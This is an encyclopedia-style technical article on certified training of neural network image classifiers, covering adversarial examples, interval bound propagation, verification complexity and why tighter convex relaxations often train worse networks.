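# Certified Training and Provably Robust Network Architectures

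## What a robustness certificate is and why networks are trained for one

Certified training is a family of methods for producing neural networks whose predictions a computer program can prove stable. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated set, usually a small ball around that input, alters the predicted class. Some methods compute a bound on the worst-case loss and train the network to minimize it, while others build the network from layers whose sensitivity is limited by design. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, usually tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks.

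### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

The subject grew out of a 2013 paper by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that very accurate networks classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would flip each prediction. The search succeeded for every image and network they tried, and a person could hardly see the difference. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

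Random noise rarely produces an adversarial example. The same team added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Testing a network on noisy images therefore reveals little about its worst-case behavior. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, soon found a much faster way to generate adversarial examples and added them to the training data, an early form of adversarial training.

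To prove anything about such changes, one must first specify which changes count, and this set is called the threat model. The standard choice is an ε-ball, meaning all inputs within distance ε of the original. Its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the ball is a box. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

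On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, and 36/255 for ℓ2. The denominator is 255 because pixel values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 such numbers (three colours for each pixel), and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows all of them to change at once, each by up to 8. The ℓ2 radius limits their combined change, so a single number may change by 36 if the others stay fixed, or all 3,072 may change by about 0.65 each. Both balls are so small that a slight rotation of the picture usually falls outside them, and a certificate for either one then doesn't cover it.

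### Bounding the worst case from both sides

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the average of the worst loss within each ball instead, which makes robust training a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

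Here θ stands for the network's weights, f for its class scores, L for the loss, y for the correct label and B(x, ε) for the ball around x. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and it is the hard part because the loss is a non-concave function of the input with many separate peaks.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Adversarial training means training on the points that such an attack finds. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps per image at radius 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against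 twenty.

The falling numbers show the weakness of the approach, since each one reflects only what a particular search failed to find. Mądry and colleagues responded to this concern by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient-based attacks but not a proof, and they granted that isolated peaks with higher loss might exist.

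A verifier approaches the same maximum from above. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set it out, the verifier computes, for every wrong class, a guaranteed minimum for the correct class's lead anywhere in the ball. Putting these minimum leads into the loss function gives a number that the true worst case cannot exceed:

loss at the point an attack finds ≤ worst-case loss over the ball ≤ loss computed from a verifier's bounds

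Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing it proves nothing about the worst-case loss itself. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give this as the reason why adversarial training comes without guarantees. Certified training, in its plain form, minimises the right-hand side, an upper bound usually computed by passing an interval for each neuron through the network. A small upper bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is small. However, the bound may be far above the true value, and then training penalises the network for failures that no input in the ball would cause.

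### What a certificate proves, and three ways to count

A certificate for an image x at radius ε proves that the network predicts the same class at every point of the ball B(x, ε), meaning that this class scores higher than every other class throughout the ball. It doesn't prove that the prediction is correct. If a network confidently classifies a dog as a cat, a certificate guarantees that it will still do so under every change within the ball. Brau and colleagues point out that correctness can't be certified while the network is in use, because that would require knowing the right answer.

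A robust network is not necessarily certifiable, because it may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, since a simple formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but it may not be robust because those distances may be tiny.

Benchmarks have labels, so there one can count the images on which a network is both right and stable. Three measures are in use.

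- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved stability over the whole ball.

Nobody can usually compute the true robust accuracy, but it always lies between two of these:

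certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, because every image with a proof is robust. True robust accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy, because a robust image survives any attack. Empirical robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered image is itself a point in the ball. A better attack can only lower empirical robust accuracy, and a better verifier can only raise certified accuracy. A wide gap between the two may mean that the attacks are weak, the verifier is weak, or both.

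### Complete and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier either proves robustness or returns no answer, and it may return no answer for an image that is robust. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds a proof or a counterexample. Most complete verifiers use branch-and-bound, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented as a common framework for several earlier methods.

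A toy network small enough to check by hand illustrates verification. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU units. (A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.) One unit receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives −x₁ − x₂, and the output y is minus the sum of the two units' outputs. The task is to prove that y is always above −5.

An attack that tries the corner (2, 2) gets y = −4. No input gives a lower value, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Interval arithmetic puts each unit between 0 and 4, so it proves only that y is at least −8, which is too weak to show that y stays above −5. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a proof. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, one unit receives zero or less and outputs zero. The other outputs at most 4, so y is at least −4. If x₁ + x₂ is below zero, the same argument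 applies with the units swapped. The interval bound was too loose because it allowed both units to reach 4 at the same time, which no input can cause.

Branch-and-bound does this at scale, starting with a bound over the whole ball. If that bound is too loose, the program picks an unstable neuron, a ReLU that is active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others, and treats the two possibilities as separate problems. (It can also split the input region.) It then bounds each part again, discards the parts it has proved safe and splits the rest further. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, but good bounds let the program discard large groups of them early.

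### How hard exact verification is

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false statements, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of its statements is true. The proof gives each variable an input between 0 and 1, and each clause a small ReLU circuit that outputs 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. A further circuit keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the clause outputs, so the sum can reach the number of clauses exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the whole formula. A method that could always decide quickly whether a network can produce a given output would therefore also solve 3-SAT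 quickly.

Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Certifying that none exists is the complementary problem and is coNP-complete (*Iterated Narrow Networks*, 2026). Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the hardness remains even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications.

None of this proves that verification needs exponential time. For years, researchers drew that conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) used it to argue that brute-force enumeration of a ReLU network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible method. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted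 the hypothesis, which removed the basis for that argument. The NP-hardness results still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

The new 3-SAT algorithms change little for anyone running a verifier. They solve 3-SAT with n variables in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), which *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes as only slightly subexponential. The paper argues that an older, weaker hypothesis, which permits savings this small, remains plausible. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

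### Getting certificates at a bearable cost

Randomized smoothing avoids the search, but its certificates hold only with high probability. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns a base network into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base network picks most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image. If the top class has probability at least p and every other class at most q, the smoothed classifier's prediction is stable within an ℓ2 radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, but the base network can be of any size and design. The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10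 image and left up to a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong.

Networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a built-in limit on how far they can stretch the distance between two inputs, can be certified without sampling or search. For other networks, a deterministic certificate has to come from a verifier, and whether it succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) measured this on CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network on which researchers compare most bound-based methods. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results for PGD training and training with interval bounds.

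| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| Interval bounds | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| Interval bounds | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

The "about 0" entries come from a test in which Mao and colleagues ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and it certified none of them. If the ten images are treated as a random draw, this result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter. It shows that the verifier could not complete the proofs in the time allowed, not that the PGD-trained networks lack robustness, since attacks at radius 2/255 failed on 72.41% of the images. The time limit was also generous, because at 1,000 seconds each, the 10,000 images of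 the CIFAR-10 test set would take almost four months on one machine.

Interval-bound training nearly closes the gap between the accuracy measured under attack and the accuracy that can be proved. At radius 2/255, the share of images that survived the attacks is only 0.11 percentage points higher than the share with a certificate, so the network's true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. However, this training lowers clean accuracy by 21 points at the smaller radius and 30 at the larger one.

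## Training with interval bounds

Certified training usually gets its upper bound from interval bound propagation (IBP). Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, used interval bounds to train certifiably robust networks in a system called DiffAI. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, then found a training schedule with which these crude bounds outperformed far more precise ones. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the state-of-the-art methods of 2026 still rely on IBP, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, built a new training loss around IBP bounds.

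### From an input box to a loss

An ℓ∞ ball is a box, so each pixel starts with an interval whose centre is its original value and whose radius is ε. A linear layer, whether fully connected or convolutional, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. It changes the box as follows:

new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W. Absolute values appear because IBP lets each input move up or down independently. In the worst case, all the inputs push the output in the same direction, so the sizes of their contributions add up.

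A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest output comes from its smallest input and its largest output from its largest input. IBP simply applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval:

new lower bound = ReLU(old lower bound)

new upper bound = ReLU(old upper bound)

The same rule works for any activation function that never decreases. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds for one pass over the training data (an epoch), compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. An earlier certified method with tighter bounds took two minutes.

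At the output, IBP needs an upper bound uⱼ on how far the score of each wrong class j can exceed that of the correct class. Subtracting the formulas for the two scores before bounding gives a tighter result than subtracting the correct class's lowest possible score from class j's highest. Suppose the correct class scores h and the wrong class scores h − 1, where h is a hidden unit between 0 and 4. Subtracting the formulas first gives −1, whatever h is. Bounding the scores separately gives 3 − 0 = 3, which fails to rule out a win by the wrong class. Gowal and colleagues therefore merged the subtraction into the last linear layer, which improved their results slightly but consistently.

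The bounds then go into the usual cross-entropy loss in place of the actual score differences:

certified loss = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes j of exp(uⱼ))

If every uⱼ is negative, IBP has proved that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly. The loss falls further as the bounds become more negative, and gradient descent can reduce it as in ordinary training.

### Where the bounds lose precision

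For example, a network might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its second layer adds them. IBP computes the bounds [−2, 2] for both h₁ and h₂, which is exact for each. It then bounds h₁ + h₂ by [−4, 4], but h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2].

As in the earlier toy network, IBP does not account for the two units sharing their inputs. h₁ and h₂ cannot both reach 2, because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) form a diamond that fills only half of the square that IBP uses.

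Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this loss by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. It is 2/4 = 0.5 in the example, and 1 would mean that IBP loses nothing. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box of radius ε, the two radii are

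best possible radius = |W₂W₁| × ε

IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| × ε

The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel, as +x₂ and −x₂ do above. The second takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation.

The error compounds with depth. If a network repeats the layer that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), every two layers double the inputs, but IBP multiplies their radius by 4. The IBP box's excess width therefore grows by a factor of 2 every two layers, and after twenty layers the box is 1,024 times too wide.

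Tightness is even lower at the start of training, when the weights are random. For two linear layers with Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues proved that tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width of the layer between them. At a width of 500, typical of the last hidden layer of CNN7, the expected size of the best box is only 5.6% of the expected size of the IBP box. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and their bound implies that it is below 0.0002 for six layers of that width. Adding ReLUs raises the tightness of two wide layers by a factor of only about 1.4.

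### Keeping the training stable

With bounds this loose, training on the certified loss at full radius from the start tends to fail. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, report that IBP training easily diverges or gets stuck in a degenerate solution unless it has a long warm-up. (A network that ignores its input is one such solution, since its bounds are perfect and its predictions useless.)

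Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by starting at ε = 0 and slowly raising it. At zero, every box is a single point and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, so the network first learns to classify and then adapts as the boxes grow. When they removed this schedule, they found that training needed it. The final training radius can exceed the test radius. For example, their best MNIST network for radius 0.1 was trained at 0.2.

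They also mixed the certified loss with the ordinary loss on unaltered images:

total loss = κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss

Gowal and colleagues lowered the weight κ from 1 to 1/2 during training, which produced networks with higher clean accuracy than training without the gradual change. Their full training procedure reached a certified accuracy of 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier result. Shi and colleagues later omitted the clean term.

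The price was a very long schedule of 3,200 epochs. CROWN-IBP, a variant that uses tighter bounds early in training, also needed between 2,000 and 3,200. Shi and colleagues looked for the reasons and found that standard ways of choosing the initial weights make the boxes explode. On average, a linear layer followed by a ReLU multiplies the width of the intervals by

n/2 × average size of a weight

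where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The factor of one half comes from the ReLU, which cuts off half of the width on average. Under Xavier initialisation, a common scheme designed for ordinary training, the multiplier is √n/4. One fully connected layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs, so it alone made the intervals 45 times wider. They instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the multiplier exactly 1.

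The new initialisation controls the size of the boxes but not their tightness in the sense of Mao and colleagues. Scaling down all the weights of a linear network shrinks the IBP box and the best possible box by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. The initialisation makes the loss manageable at the start of training, but the network still has to learn weights for which IBP is accurate.

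IBP training also deactivates ReLU units. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is zero or less, the unit outputs zero for every point in the ball, so its output interval has zero width. Gradient descent therefore tends to push units into this state, where they contribute nothing to classification and pass back no gradient. Shi and colleagues countered this by putting batch normalisation after every layer, whereas earlier certified networks had used it in some layers at most. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values to a stable mean and variance across a batch of images. This shifts the intervals towards zero, so fewer of them are entirely negative.

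Finally, they added two penalties during the warm-up. One applies when the average interval in a layer grows much wider than the intervals at the input. The other applies when active units contribute far more or far less than inactive ones to a layer's mean and variance. Both penalties fade to zero as ε reaches its target. The table shows CNN7's results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with different combinations of these changes, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs.

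| Changes to IBP training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| The same, with the new initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| The same, with both penalties instead | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All of them | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Full batch normalisation gives the largest gain. The new initialisation slightly hurts results when used without the penalties, perhaps because it also reduces the variation in the network's outputs while training is still close to ordinary training. It helps when combined with the penalties, and Shi and colleagues found it more useful in deeper networks, where the boxes can explode over more layers. They estimated that training takes 2.6 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 45 card-hours for the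 original recipe.

### How training makes loose bounds tight

This recipe changes the network so that IBP's bounds end up close to exact, without making IBP itself more precise. Gowal and colleagues compared the share of images that IBP alone could certify with the share that an exact solver could certify, given ten minutes per image and a fallback that needed less compute if the solver ran out of time. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the figures were 31.56% for IBP and 32.04% for the solver. The gap was wider at 2/255, with 44.12% for IBP and 50.02% for the solver.

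In a network of two linear layers, an input can affect an output along one path through each hidden unit, and the strength of a path is the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues showed that IBP is exact for such a network on every input box if and only if, for each input and output, no two paths have strengths with opposite signs. In the example above, x₂ reaches the sum with weight +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, so IBP is inexact. Networks with no negative weights always meet this condition, but some networks with negative weights also do.

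The condition is very restrictive. If none of the weights is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix W₂W₁ determine all its other signs. In a 100 × 100 matrix, only 199 of the 10,000 signs can vary freely. Two such layers could not output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ while keeping IBP exact. With more layers the restriction becomes stricter, because more paths have to agree. Training for tight interval bounds therefore acts as strong regularisation, meaning pressure towards a smaller class of functions, and this is a large part of why IBP reduces clean accuracy so much.

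Mao and colleagues also proved that, for linear networks and under some technical assumptions, a small training step that reduces the extra loss caused by the boxes cannot reduce tightness. They have since formalised all the paper's proofs in Lean, a proof checker.

Finding the best possible box is intractable in ReLU networks, so the tightness ratio was computed for an extremely small box around each image, within which no ReLU switches on or off and the network is effectively linear. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value up to radius 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1. For a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, tightness at radius 2/255 was 0.001 after PGD training and 0.803 after IBP training. At 8/255, the values were 0.007 and 0.977.

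In a three-layer network, the regularisation needed for such tight bounds lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), where a complete verifier can work with looser bounds. It helped at radii of about 0.01 and above.

The analysis also helps explain why CNN7 has seven layers. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers at radius 2/255 and counted the training images that IBP could certify. The count peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though extra layers should let a network fit its training data better. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that. They suggest that very deep networks start with such loose bounds that training has to regularise them heavily, which outweighs the benefit of added capacity.

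Added width does less harm than added depth because it loosens the initial bounds much more slowly. As the width of CNN7 increased from half to sixteen times the standard, the number of certified training images kept rising, although by less each time. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised the certified accuracy of IBP training from 55.85% to 56.18% at radius 2/255. The paper reports an improvement in every setting, but in its own results the certified accuracy of plain IBP training fell from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

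IBP needs wide layers for a geometric reason. If the data vary in only k directions within a much larger input space, a layer with k units can pass on every data point without loss, but each unit has to mix many inputs, and boxes fit mixed directions badly. For k = 100, the formulas of Mao and colleagues imply that the IBP radius after reconstruction is about 64 times the original, and even the best possible box is about 8 times too large. A layer as wide as the input could copy each value without enlarging the box. Width may also help the optimiser. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) analysed the training process, and Mao and colleagues summarise its result as convergence to a global optimum, with high probability, in sufficiently wide networks.

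### What interval bounds can certify in principle

Although exact interval bounds restrict the weights heavily, IBP can certify more than very simple functions. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region lie within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box.

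The theorem is possible because IBP's precision depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Baader and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function, which is 1 for inputs below 0, 0 for inputs above 1, and a straight line in between. On the interval [0, 1], IBP bounds the output of one network by [0, 1.5] and the output of the other by the exact range, [0, 1].

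Their general construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Each network adds at most the height of its slice to the total, even under interval arithmetic. If the function stays well above or well below a slice throughout the input box, IBP computes that slice's contribution exactly. Only slices near the function's minimum and maximum on the box can cause errors, and these errors are small because the slices are thin.

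This proves that suitable networks exist but gives no practical way to find them. Each slice network is a sum of bumps placed on a grid that covers the input space, and for CIFAR-10 images a grid with just two points along each axis would have 2³⁰⁷² points. An efficient way to convert existing networks is also unlikely to exist. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), which extended the theorem to other activation functions, showed that translating arbitrary networks into a form that interval analysis can handle is NP-hard.

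*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved a result that seems to contradict the existence theorem. Its data set has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. The paper proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape allows IBP to certify all three points at every one of those radii.

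For example, the function 1 − |x| is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it classifies the three points with the greatest possible robustness. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On the interval from −r to r, IBP bounds each ReLU separately, as if both could reach r at the same time. This gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so IBP certifies the middle point only for radii below 1/2.

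A better network could push this limit closer to 1, but no network can remove it. Any network that is robust at every radius below 1 must output zero at both −1 and 1, because it changes sign there. Mirman and colleagues showed that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, then the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. IBP therefore cannot rule out zero on some interval inside (−1, 1), so certification always fails at some radius below 1.

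The two theorems are compatible because the existence theorem lets the network depend on the radius. For a radius of 0.99, 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on all three intervals, so the existence theorem with δ below 0.01 gives a network that IBP can certify there. For a radius of 0.999, it gives a different network with a smaller δ. The impossibility theorem concerns a single network that must work at every radius up to 1. As the radius approaches 1, the minimum of 1 − |x| approaches zero, which leaves no room for error.

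Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. That seems too strong for the usual benchmarks, which test one fixed radius and don't require robustness all the way to the midpoint between two classes. The gap more plausibly arises because a suitable network of reasonable size is hard to find.

Their other theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points with any such network. At radius 0.5, the limit applies from nine points onward. To rise and fall repeatedly, a network with one hidden layer must add bent lines whose slopes largely cancel. IBP adds the sizes of the slopes without this cancellation, so with enough points the output interval for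 one of them must include zero. The networks in the existence theorem avoid this by using further layers to clip each bump before adding it to the rest.

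## Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

A convex relaxation replaces a network's exact set of possible outputs with a larger convex set. Most relaxations, unlike IBP, track how each neuron depends on the input. They give much tighter bounds than IBP on an ordinary network, but at large radii they usually train worse networks.

### From a triangle to straight-line bounds

Take an unstable ReLU whose input v lies between −1 and 2. IBP keeps only the fact that the output y lies between 0 and 2. On a graph of y against v, this allows a rectangle of area 6. The smallest convex set that contains the true graph is a triangle of area 1, with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2):

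y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ 2(v + 1)/3

At v = 0, the true output is 0, but the interval allows values up to 2 and the triangle allows values up to 2/3. For an input range from l to u, the triangle's upper bound is y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

Because the triangle has two lower sides, the number of constraints on a single neuron can grow exponentially with network depth. Relaxations that need less computation therefore keep only one lower line. CROWN, which another group published as DeepPoly, uses y ≥ v if u is larger than −l and y ≥ 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives y ≥ v and a region of area 1.5. DeepZ uses a lower line parallel to the upper one, here y ≥ 2v/3, which gives a parallelogram of area 2. A parallelogram is a simple zonotope (the shape produced by applying a linear map to a box).

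Straight lines help because they can be added before anyone puts in numbers. The earlier example had h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the network now applies a ReLU to each and adds the results. The true sum lies between 0 and 2, and IBP gives [0, 4]. Under DeepZ and CROWN, each ReLU's output is at most h/2 + 1, so the sum is at most

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

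The x₂ terms cancel, which IBP cannot achieve. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) apply DeepZ to this network in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* and get a lower bound of −1, which is worse than IBP's 0. So a relaxation that is tighter than IBP on most networks can still give a looser bound on a particular one.

### Four ways to train on tighter bounds

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks with one hidden layer on a semidefinite bound. They wrote the worst case as the maximum of a quadratic expression, then replaced products of pairs of variables with the entries of a matrix that only has to be positive semidefinite. The bound captures interactions between neurons, but the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of variables, and semidefinite methods have stayed limited to small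 networks.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) starts from the triangle relaxation. Finding the worst case under the triangle constraints is a linear program, and any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid bound, though not necessarily the tightest. The method uses a dual solution that is quick to compute instead of solving the program, and the resulting bound is the same as DeepZ's. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) reports that the method first scaled to four-layer networks and later, with random projections, to much larger ones. It remained slow and needed a lot of memory.

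CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020), cuts the cost by using IBP for the ranges of all hidden neurons and CROWN only for the final output. The cost then grows linearly with depth, whereas CROWN's grows quadratically. The training loss uses a mixture of two bounds:

β × CROWN-IBP bound + (1 − β) × IBP bound

The weight β falls from 1 to 0 during training, so training ends on pure IBP. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Lee and colleagues compare a certified accuracy of 33.06% with this shift, a figure from the literature, with 26.66% in their own run without it. At 2/255, the shift lowers certified accuracy, with 47.74% against 53.78% without it.

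*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) used the relaxation to define a search space for an attack. Its method, COLT, passes a zonotope through the first layers and uses PGD to search it for a point on which the remaining layers perform badly. It trains those layers on that point, then freezes one more layer and repeats. COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, compared with 45.5% for DiffAI, the early interval-based system. At 8/255 the two were almost level, at 27.5% and 27.2%.

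### The paradox

Jovanović and colleagues first measured the tightness of each relaxation on one fixed, normally trained MNIST network. They certified test images at 100 radii and took the area under the resulting curve, so a higher number means tighter bounds. They then trained new networks with each relaxation. In the table, CROWN-IBP means the relaxation alone, without the shift to IBP, and hBox is a hybrid that treats linear layers exactly but uses intervals for unstable ReLUs.

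| Relaxation | Tightness on the fixed network | Certified accuracy after training, MNIST, radius 0.3 | Certified accuracy after training, CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hBox row is the most informative because, on any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best weights for IBP. Gradient descent still found worse weights with hBox on both datasets, so the problem must lie in how training finds the weights.

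Each network also becomes suited to the relaxation used in its training. IBP certified none of the test images for the MNIST network trained with CROWN. On the network trained with IBP, IBP certified 86.8%, while neither CROWN nor DeepZ certified more than 46.7%. Comparing each network under its own relaxation could therefore mislead. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran the same complete verifier on all their networks, and IBP training still did best on a small convolutional network at both standard radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

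Tighter bounds are less of a disadvantage at small radii. On a fully connected MNIST network at radius 0.1, Jovanović and colleagues got 92.5% with DeepZ, 91.6% with CROWN and 89.5% with IBP. Even so, Mao and colleagues called the interval relaxation the most effective one for training in their 2025 CTBENCH comparison, and Melis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that tighter relaxations consistently do worse.

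### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of a relaxation, continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights can only cause a tiny change in the bounds. CROWN is not continuous because its lower line for a ReLU switches abruptly between flat and sloped. In the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w, CROWN uses the flat line when w is slightly below zero and gives a lower bound of 1, which is exact. When w is slightly above zero, it uses the sloped line and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient on either side of zero doesn't reflect this drop, so gradient descent can step over it and end up in a worse region. hBox has similar jumps where a ReLU becomes stable. IBP and DeepZ are always continuous.

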